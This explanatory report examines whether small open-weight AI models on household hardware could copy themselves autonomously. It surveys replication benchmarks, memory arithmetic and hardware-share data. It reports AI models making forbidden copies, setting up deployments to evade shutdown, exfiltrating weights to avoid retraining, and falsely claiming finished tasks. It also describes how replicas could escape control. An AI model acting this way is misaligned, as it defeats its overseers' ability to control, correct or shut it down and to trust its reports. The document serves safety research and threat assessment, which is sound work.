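# Whether AI models small enough for household hardware could replicate autonomously

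## The question and the terms it needs

Autonomous replication means an AI agent obtaining machines or money, installing working copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues wrote that a system would need to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. Much of the worry since then has concerned the largest models. As small models have improved, it has become worth asking whether a language model that fits on a gaming PC, a laptop or a cheap TV box could do all this. "Small" here means about 40 billion parameters or fewer, where parameters are the numbers that make up a trained model.

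Size matters because it determines who can switch a model off. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). A model of that size has to run in a datacenter, where its developer can watch it and shut it down. Many small models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and no company controls where they run afterwards. Unplugging one household PC stops only the copy on that PC. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that nobody can contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, so people would have to disable every copy.

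Small models can be hard to control even before they act on their own. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that if developers release a dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored computing cluster, it may become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Homes are harder to monitor than clusters. The paper also cautions that a system could replicate widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm, a point that more alarming accounts tend to omit. Kinniment and colleagues worried more about the number of copies than their intelligence, because ransomware, blackmail and other low-tech crimes grow as more copies commit them. Even without a central off switch, defenders could look for signs of spread. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026)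 reports that a spreading model has to send very large files between devices that rarely communicate, which internet providers could notice.

### What a model is made of

A model's *parameters*, also called *weights*, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses Llama, Meta's family of models, as its example of an open-weight model, one whose weights the public can download. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters. Its weight files came to about 119 GB in the tests by Air and colleagues, or roughly one byte per parameter. To run on a new machine, an agent must get files like these onto it, either by sending them from the old machine or by downloading them again from a public site.

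*Quantization* shrinks the files by storing each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, with some loss of quality. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), a paper about models that run on personal devices, applied 4-bit storage to four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The largest is a version of Llama 3, whose 3 billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 1.5 GB at 4 bits.

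A *mixture-of-experts* model divides much of its network into parts and uses only a few of them at a time. The name Qwen3.6-35B-A3B indicates that the model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at any step. The number of active parameters determines how fast the model runs, but it still needs enough memory for all 35 billion because the next step may use different parts. The most common mistake in this area is to see "3B active" and conclude that the model would fit on a TV box.

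Models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, so tokens are the natural unit for measuring their work. In one comparison, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model finished a software task in as few as 17,416 tokens.

*Distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one reason to expect small models to keep improving without getting larger. *Token Utility for On-Policy Distillation via Local Trust-Region Optimization* (2026), for example, used larger "teacher" models to improve smaller "students" at mathematical reasoning. A student may also learn its teacher's mistakes. The paper tested only mathematics, and a student that improves at mathematics does not necessarily learn to administer someone else's computer.

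### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the ordinary software around it that lets it run commands, keep notes and work in repeated steps. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the harness as everything in the agent that is "fixed code rather than model output". One example is Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, which Air and colleagues used as the harness for the Qwen model with 122 billion parameters.

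A model and its harness together make an *agent*. In one example from Kinniment and colleagues, an agent had to summarize a text file. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to open the file. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back for the next step. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or something stops it. An agent that installs itself on a new machine uses the same loop, with many more steps and many more chances to fail.

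The choice of harness can greatly change how many tokens a model needs. The 27-billion-parameter model that finished its task in 17,416 tokens under one harness needed 2.4 million under another. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* attributes the difference to the choice of software and considers only the arrangement that used fewer tokens viable on a single workstation. The evidence comes from one model on one task, so the exact ratio should not be given much weight, but it suggests that parameter count alone is not enough to judge what a model could do at home. It also means that an agent copying itself needs to transfer more than its weights. Air and colleagues required their agents to transfer the weights, the harness and the prompt, which contains the written instructions that start the agent.

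### Three classes of household hardware

Memory is the measure that separates household machines for this purpose, because a model's weights have to sit in memory while it runs.

The TV box, a small Android device that plugs into a television, is at the bottom of the range. The ones Nolan describes cost about $55 and have 4 GB of memory, some of which the operating system uses. TV boxes matter because they are numerous and poorly secured. According to Stanciuc, Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included over two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

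The middle class of hardware is an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory, which the model must also share with the operating system and any open programs. A model of 26 billion parameters, the size of one version of Google's Gemma 4, takes 13 GB at 4 bits per weight. That leaves 3 GB for everything else, which is tight at best.

The strongest household machine is a gaming PC whose graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of its own memory. Air and colleagues cite a threshold from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that puts the limit for such cards at about 40 billion parameters. On that basis they describe Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful of the small models they tested, as running on consumer-grade hardware. Their own runs used an A100, a datacenter card with 80 GB. At 16 bits, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take 54 GB, more than any household card holds, so a home user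 would have to run a quantized copy. The A100 runs do not show whether that copy would do as well, so it would have to be tested.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A small model that can run at home can't necessarily copy itself, and one that can copy itself can't necessarily sustain a growing population. Public discussion often treats these three abilities as the same.

Small models can run on modest hardware. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* used a 27-billion-parameter model on its researchers' own machines, and the model completed the software task in ten of twelve configurations. In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic even split the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 across fifteen TV boxes, though it produced less than half a token per second. It is still unclear whether a model can run fast enough on such hardware to be useful.

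Copying requires much more, and the term needs a precise definition. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the *replica*, the copy on the new machine, answered requests. They separately tested whether a replica could copy itself again, a stricter standard and the one that matters for spread. Their agents also had help that an agent outside the experiment would lack. Each was told the name of its target, and each target had a known kind of weakness and a graphics processor big enough for the model. Air and colleagues themselves think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. Success on separate steps is even weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a set of tests for these steps called RepliBench. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute expressly declines to treat passing every test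 as proof that a model can replicate from start to finish.

A population of copies grows only if copies are made faster than they are lost. If the average copy takes four days to make another but survives only three before an owner resets the device or a crash ends it, the population will die out even if every copy can reproduce. There is little evidence about these rates. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a population on cheap devices to double over days, but that is a projection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI systems had shown the ability to keep operating despite attempts to stop them only in certain laboratory settings. A large population may also have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about the computing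 power of 40 H100s, Nvidia's high-end datacenter chips. At that rate, matching one chip would take some 50,000 devices.

The Anthropic study shows how the claims get mixed up. Its researchers ran the model on real TV boxes but tested copying on cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Someone reading the headlines could easily think that a model had spread from one TV box to the next.

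### Ability, inclination and who starts it

Whether an agent *can* replicate is a separate question from whether it *would*. Most of the research measures ability, and some of it deliberately keeps willingness from affecting the results. When an agent built by Kinniment and colleagues refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, then let it continue. The overseer did this ten times in one long run, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

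A success rate also depends on whether refusals count as failures. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B refused to take part in 11 of 59 runs and produced a working replica in 16 of the other 48. The 33% success rate they report excludes the refusals. Counting them as failures lowers it to 27%. The higher figure seems the right one to use for an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

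The evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Particular situations can lead models to attempt replication, but there is little sign that current models seek opportunities to do so.

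A model's own inclination to replicate hardly matters when a person launches it, because that person supplies the goal, picks the model and can remove its tendency to refuse beforehand. An agent acting on its own initiative has to arrive at the goal by itself. A large proprietary model would also have to get its weights out of its developer's datacenter, whereas a small open-weight model's weights are already public.

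Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, raised this point against the Anthropic study. Nolan reports his objections that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. The first two objections count against the claim that a model chose to spread, but they do little to weaken a claim about ability, because a criminal would also launch the program and tell it what to do. Autonomous replication allows a human to start the process but rules out human help after that. The third objection is more serious, because an agent that can enter only machines without passwords can spread to far fewer of them.

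### Small enough and capable enough

For household replication to work, a model must be small enough to fit on the hardware and capable enough to replicate. Each condition is easy to meet alone. The 3-billion-parameter Llama, at 1.5 GB, would fit on a TV box, but nobody has shown a model of that size replicating. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Watkins, a security expert, judged that a model like Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful, could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. The dispute is over models between these extremes. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to string them together. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a simplified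 version of the whole process.

The same model has to pass both tests, in the same form and on the same machine. A result from a full-precision model on an 80 GB card may not hold for a 4-bit copy on a 24 GB card, because the compression that makes the model fit may also make it less capable. The model also has to fit on every machine it tries to move to. If it needs a 32 GB graphics card, it can spread only to other computers with that much graphics memory, and most homes do not have one. Splitting the model across several weak devices avoids this limit, but then each new copy has to take over a whole group of devices and keep them connected.

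## What tests of autonomous replication ask of a model

Researchers have tested AI agents for autonomous replication since at least 2023, nearly always using the most capable models of the time. These tests can also be a standard for small models, but the tests need adapting because some steps apply only to a proprietary model inside its developer's datacenter.

### The twelve tasks of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues worked on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and the team later became the independent organization METR. Their definition of replication does not require a system to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked the weights. An open-weight model's weights are public from the day of its release, so the 2023 definition suits small models better than some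 later definitions do.

The team gave its agents twelve tasks. The simplest were searching a computer for a password, listing the BBC's ten most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. Others were creating a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service, counting the dogs in a picture and finding the email addresses of a company's new employees. Three came closer to replication: installing GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a rented server; writing a new agent; and making an agent restart whenever its machine reboots. The team considered the last two nearly as hard as replication. One was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, and the other was retraining a 7-billion-parameter model to handle longer texts.

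Three of the four agents ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the target, built an unconvincing copy of a login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site. When the Claude agent tried to set up automatic restarts, it guessed where its own program was stored instead of looking. It then tested its work with a command that would have shut it down if the real program had been on that machine. Both agents had reasonable plans but failed because they didn't check their assumptions or recover from errors.

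Since the team had chosen tasks easier than real replication, it could conclude that these agents were far from capable of it, but it did not extend that conclusion to the next generation. The released version of GPT-4 had completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful. If ordinary fine-tuning can have that effect, a poor result from an open-weight model could soon be out of date, because anyone can train the model further.

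### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, is more systematic. The researchers adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an outcome through everything that has to happen first. They worked backwards from a replicating agent to four domains, which they divided into 20 task families and 86 individual tasks.

| Domain | An example task | How leading models did in early 2025 |
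|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message checks | Handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency well, but failed the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple security, but struggled with more realistic defenses |
| Replicating onto compute | Install a working copy on another machine, which must then do the same | Struggled |
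| Persisting | Build software that directs a network of machines, following a fixed specification | Struggled to set up agents that would keep running |

In *RepliBench*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Both results use pass@10, which gives a model ten attempts at a task and counts at least one success as a pass. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. This reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%, so a model can score 50% on a task that it fails in about fourteen of every fifteen attempts.

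Allowing a model ten attempts at a task is a sensible way to spot an ability early, but a poor way to predict whether an agent would complete a real sequence of steps. An agent can retry a failed download any number of times, but a cloud company that has flagged its account for fraud probably won't give it ten chances.

Models failed most clearly at the identity check, which resembled those banks run on new customers. They had to produce a photograph and a matching identity document good enough to fool a simple checking system, and none did. The institute expected scores to improve substantially as image generators got better. Models also sometimes lost points because they reported finishing tasks they had never started, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. These failures don't show that the models couldn't have done the work.

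UK AISI reported in December 2025 that success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations had risen from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The evaluations test separate, simplified tasks, so these rates do not measure a model's chance of replicating. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

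The series also stops in summer 2025, and the most capable models have improved since. In Air and colleagues' end-to-end tests, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% for the May 2025 release to 81% for the February 2026 release.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

An agent that cannot do every step of replication cannot replicate, but one that passes a separate test of each step may still be unable to replicate. In a component test, each task begins on a clean machine, with clear instructions and whatever the earlier steps should have produced. A real agent has to work with what its own earlier steps produced, including mistakes it hasn't noticed. Failures also compound across steps. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time, with no chance to retry, completes all ten only about 11% of the time. RepliBench also simulates many outside services,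 and nobody in the simulation is trying to catch the agent.

The AI Security Institute therefore uses the benchmark mainly as evidence that a model can't replicate. A model that can't perform every task probably can't replicate. A perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate or that it would try to, as the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out.

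Failing a component test rules out replication only if the agent can't get around the step being tested. Small models can get around two of the obstacles that stopped the leading models of 2025. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, and an agent that takes over badly secured home devices doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent a server. The remaining steps are installing a copy and keeping it running, where the leading models were also weak. Only failures on those two steps would be evidence against household replication.

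The result also depends on how hard the testers tried to help the model succeed. Kinniment and colleagues stressed that they had measured the particular agents they built, not the upper limit of what the models could do. A better harness or some fine-tuning might turn a failure into a pass. If a small model fails in a basic harness with no special training, the test shows only that this agent could not do the step. Concluding that the model itself cannot do it requires repeated failures after serious efforts to help it succeed.

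### Replication when someone is trying to stop it

METR introduced its "rogue replication" threat model in November 2024. A year later, in an evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarized it as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to evade shutdown. A list of tasks leaves out the law enforcement and company fraud teams that would be looking for the agent. Because of them, METR expects that the agent would need to carry out much more complex operations, and far more reliably, than current tests require.

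METR roughly estimated the gap using *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, but its 80% time horizon was only about 30 minutes. METR projected an upper limit of about 13 and a half hours for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for rogue replication. One of its examples of a task beyond 20 hours is setting up a language-model server that survives hardware failures, which is very similar to what a copy would need to last on old household devices.

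That projection has expired, and it never covered small models. It also relied on software tasks, which tend to overstate agents' abilities. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. But METR's threshold may be too high for some household cases. An agent running on neglected TV boxes might attract less attention than one using a cloud account, at least while there are few copies.

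*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, defines rogue replication as producing a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives the task its first members had, so a single successful copy is not enough. The framework suggests that organizations cap how many agents can exist and how much they can spend. These caps can restrain a company's own agents, but not a model that someone outside the company has downloaded.

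### SOCK and its two scales

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed grading agents on two scales instead of pass or fail. One scale measures how far an agent can copy itself, from duplicating a file (level 0) to spreading across networks (level 4) and managing copies on many systems (level 5). The other measures how well a copy persists, from stopping when the program that started it stops to surviving in the machine's hardware. The scales are useful because they distinguish between achievements that people often call "replication", such as a program copying itself into the next folder or moving to a stranger's computer.

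In the benchmark's five tasks, the agent must duplicate its own code, start a new process, leave something running in the background, schedule a program to relaunch, and copy its code into a neighboring container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. They reached level 2 on both scales, the highest level the tasks cover. Spreading from one home to another would require at least level 3, transfer to a remote machine, which the benchmark does not test. It also does not test whether an agent can obtain money and computing power.

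The agents in SOCK copied code, not weights. Each container had 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, so its disk could not hold even a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which takes up 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. A pass therefore shows only that an agent can move its harness, which is much smaller than the weights.

The overall scores are also hard to interpret because they combine success with speed, stealth and economy. Two very low task scores can give a model a low overall score even if it passed every task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and finished last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first. The number of tasks passed is easier to interpret, but it is still weak evidence with only one run per task.

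### The missing scores for small models

Hardly any of this evidence concerns small models. Kinniment and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude, and used small models only as something for the agents to install or retrain. The headline RepliBench scores are for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Of SOCK's eight models, the only open-weight one was GLM-4.5, which has far more than 40 billion parameters.

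For a model that fits on a gaming PC, the best evidence comes from end-to-end studies such as the one by Air and colleagues. These show whether a small model completed a particular sequence of steps, but they don't cover everything RepliBench does. RepliBench scores for a 4-bit model of about 27 billion parameters would be very useful, particularly those for installing copies and persisting.

### Whether models try to replicate

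Researchers studying models' inclination to replicate have given small models more attention. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, with 32 billion each. This study is the source of the figure of more than half that Air and colleagues cite for replication under pressure.

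Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed by software called Kubernetes, and had permission to change how the cluster ran. In one scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. The instructions did not mention replication, but the obvious solution was to start more copies of the service. Over ten trials per model, the researchers counted how often an agent started more copies than the job required.

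| Model | Trials with at least one new copy | Trials with more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |

The small models clearly started too many copies, though fewer when they reasoned before acting. The excess was modest. Claude Sonnet 4 started two copies per trial, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning averaged 4.4. An engineer in a hurry might do the same. This looks more like poor judgment about resources than an attempt to spread, because the agents were using permissions they had, on machines they were supposed to manage, to finish their assigned job, and the cluster's own software did the copying.

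The results were more worrying when the instructions forbade agents to use or interfere with cluster resources. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made copies in 90% of trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Zhang and colleagues write that all the Claude models complied, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 continued in every trial. When the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in three trials out of ten, up from two. They interpret this as self-preservation overriding a rule, but one extra trial is weak evidence for that.

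In the other main scenario, an outside process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The lasting solution was to set up a new, separate deployment that the process would not reach, which the researchers call an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of trials. Qwen3-32B did it once in ten trials with reasoning enabled and never without it, and the other two small models never did. In most attempts, the small models only added copies to the deployment that was being cut back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later report from the same Shanghai laboratory, reuses both scenarios.

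The evidence of motive is stronger for one large model. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights, copying them out of its developer's control, in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers had to construct a very particular situation to get this behavior.

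UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts at replication, but that finding is now a year old. Fortune (2026) has since reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Breaking out is not the same as replicating, but it makes the absence of spontaneous attempts in earlier tests less reassuring.

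### Why companies lowered the priority

While measured ability was rising, two leading developers gave replication a smaller role in deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of protections. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it in 2024 to a "checkpoint", which does not by itself require those protections, and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026.

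OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It moved autonomous replication into its "research categories", areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A risk that fails any one of these criteria is not tracked, so the change does not mean that OpenAI thinks replication is impossible or harmless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists loss of control as a risk, including cases where a model evades its developer's controls.

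These decisions have little bearing on household hardware, because the companies were setting rules for their own models, and many of the small-model results come from Alibaba's Qwen family, which those rules don't cover.

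## Working out whether a model fits on household hardware

A model must fit in a machine's memory to attempt any of these tests on it. Simple arithmetic can check this, although the shortest version of the calculation slightly overstates what will fit.

### The memory calculation

The memory a model needs has three parts:

memory = weights + working memory + overhead

The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. If you count parameters in billions, the result is in gigabytes, so a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. The formula gives 8 GB for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits. That agrees with *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), a study of small models on four phones, where the 16-bit version was too big for the phones with 4 GB and 8 GB of memory.

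Real 4-bit files are larger than the formula suggests because they usually keep some weights at higher precision and include the scaling factors that turn 4-bit numbers back into usable weights. Epoch AI therefore allows 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, and some files exceed that. The 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 27B in *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a study of clinical language models on consumer processors, was 16.65 GB, 23% more than the formula gives. The gap can be proportionally wider for very small models. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a 4-bit copy of Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that was 768 MB instead of 500 MB.

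The overhead is the memory that the surrounding software uses, and the model has to fit in what remains of the device's advertised memory. Epoch AI allows about 2 GB for overhead on a graphics card. Saxton's 4 GB computer, which was also running home automation, had about 3 GB free. The 8 GB phone in *Nexus* (2026), a study of AI on personal devices, had about 7 GB available for apps.

### Why long sessions need more memory

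A model writes one token at a time and refers back to the earlier text as it does so. To avoid processing that text again for every new token, it stores some intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token at each layer of the network. This store is the *KV cache*, and in a standard design it grows in direct proportion to the text:

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

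The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer.

For a model built like Meta's Llama, Epoch AI estimates that the cache takes about 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens and 15 GiB for 20,000 (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). That is 0.8 to 0.9 MB per token. Other designs need much less. A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 one-byte numbers per head uses 131 KB per token, so 20,000 tokens take only 2.6 GB. Many newer models share keys and values this way, so Epoch AI's figures look high for them.

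The cache needs little memory when a chatbot answers a short question, but it needs more for an agent, because the record that the harness sends back at each step keeps growing. The output from installing software can add thousands of tokens. The cache only has to hold the longest record in use at one time, so the model that used 2.4 million tokens on one software task did not need memory for all of them at once.

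Air and colleagues had to work around this kind of limit even on datacenter hardware. With open-weight models, they had one agent break into the target and then start another, with an empty record, to transfer the weights and set up the replica. A single agent might have run out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Both a model's design and the available memory can limit context, and a household card makes the limit tighter. Splitting the job created another point of failure, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model failed more often at the handoff than at any other stage. An agent could instead summarize or delete old parts of its record, but it might then lose track of where it put a file.

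### Four models on three kinds of machine

The table shows whether four models would fit on each class of household hardware, without splitting a model over several devices.

| Model at 4 bits | Weights, by the formula | TV box, 4 GB | Laptop, 16 GB | Gaming PC, 24 or 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.5 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | Does not fit | Fits, with several GB left for working memory | Fits easily |
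| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit in practice | Fits, with about 5 GB left on a 24 GB card or 13 GB on a 32 GB card |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 372 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Measurements on small computers support the first row. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model used at most about 1.3 GB of memory. Google's *Mastering Edge AI on Raspberry Pi with LiteRT and Gemma* gives a peak of 1,432 MB for Gemma 4 E2B, a somewhat larger model, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Saxton had a 4-billion-parameter model ready, but it needed an estimated 3.6 GB and the board had only 3 GB free. The limit for a 4 GB device that is still doing its normal job therefore seems to be below 4 billion parameters.

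By the formula, the 27-billion-parameter model just fits on a 16 GB laptop, but the 16.65 GB file in *Capacity over TFLOPS* is larger than the laptop's entire memory. On a 24 GB graphics card, that file and 2 GB of overhead leave a little over 5 GB, enough for about 6,000 tokens at Epoch AI's rate or about 40,000 with the 64-layer design, which uses less memory per token. A 32 GB card has room for about 15,000 and 100,000 tokens respectively. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore support very different session lengths on the same PC.

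The table includes GLM-5.2 because it is the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, called it the first open-weight model that feels right as a general agent in coding harnesses. Its weights alone would fill twelve 32 GB cards. All 744 billion parameters have to fit in memory, even though only 40 billion, the usual size limit for a top gaming card, are active at a time. A conference summary by AI Engineer (2026) reports that the model can run in a 4-bit format on a DGX Station, an expensive Nvidia workstation, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards.

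Stronger compression doesn't solve the problem, because GLM-5.2 would still take 186 GB at 2 bits per weight. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes files that store most of a mixture-of-experts model at about 2 bits per weight and the parts every token uses at 8 bits. It credits this and other advances with bringing DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to consumer hardware. Even at 2 bits throughout, that model takes 71 GB, more than twice what a 32 GB card holds.

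### Where the 40-billion limit comes from

Epoch AI calculated the largest model that would fit entirely on one gaming card. It took the card's memory, subtracted 6.6 GiB for the cache and 2 GiB for overhead, and divided the rest by 0.54 bytes per parameter. This gives about 40 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, and about 27 billion for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB.

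Both limits assume 4-bit weights and only 8,000 tokens of text. Epoch AI puts the cache for 20,000 tokens at 15 GiB, which by the same calculation lowers the limits to about 25 billion parameters on the 32 GB card and 11 billion on the 24 GB card. Epoch AI acknowledges that its limits are on the high side for long texts, but adds that the cache can be shrunk. A 40-billion-parameter model is therefore realistic for an agent only if sessions are short or its cache is small.

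### How many homes have such a card

The best available figures on graphics card memory come from Valve's monthly survey of PCs that use its Steam games store. In the November 2026 survey, 2.32% of PCs had a 24 GB card and 35.01% had an 8 GB card, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Cards with 32 GB, such as the RTX 5090, are rarer still. A year earlier, HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* put the RTX 5090's share at 0.36%.

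These numbers are unreliable, and the data support only a rough range of about 2 to 6%. TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* reported that the April 2026 survey put cards with 24 GB or more at 6.19%. It is unlikely that enough people got rid of expensive cards in seven months to explain the later drop. According to PC Gamer, Valve acknowledged early in 2026 that its software had misreported the memory of some graphics cards. HotHardware later suspected that the survey was counting ordinary memory that some PCs share with a built-in graphics chip, which would make large cards look more common than they are. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, also questioned the November memory counts.

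About 2.32% of Steam users' PCs have a 24 GB card. The share of homes with one is almost certainly lower, because many homes have no gaming PC, but nobody can calculate it from a survey of Steam users. At 2.32%, every 10 million gaming PCs would still include 232,000 with a 24 GB card.

Far more PCs could hold a 27-billion-parameter model in ordinary memory than in graphics-card memory. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 37.38% of the surveyed PCs had 32 GB of ordinary memory. *Capacity over TFLOPS* ran its 27-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards. It tested a desktop with 67 GB of memory and a 6 GB graphics card, and a laptop with 34 GB of memory, on which the model was slightly too large to run comfortably. The graphics-card figures therefore undercount the PCs that could hold a model of this size, but they may be a better guide to how many could run it at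 a useful speed, because the model runs more slowly on ordinary processors.

### What 4-bit storage costs in quality

A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 therefore rounds its weights, which slightly changes the probability the model gives each possible next token. The model usually still picks the same token, but sometimes picks a different one.

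The small changes that quantization makes to a model's output seldom alter its answer to a multiple-choice question. They are more likely to make an agent fail, because it has to reproduce file names, passwords and command options exactly, over many steps. Suppose that quantization reduced a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 98%. Its score on a benchmark of short questions would barely change. But if it could not correct mistakes, its chance of finishing a 50-step task would fall from 61% to 36%. A good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence that a quantized agent can do a long task.

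Quantization tends to reduce quality more below 4 bits, according to Epoch AI, but the number of bits isn't the only factor. *Mobile AI Factory* found that the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, can also change a model's accuracy, and therefore recommends testing the exact file that each engine will run, not a generic quantized copy. *Nexus* notes that a model's answers can differ slightly between devices, even without any random choice of words, because different processors do the same arithmetic in a different order.

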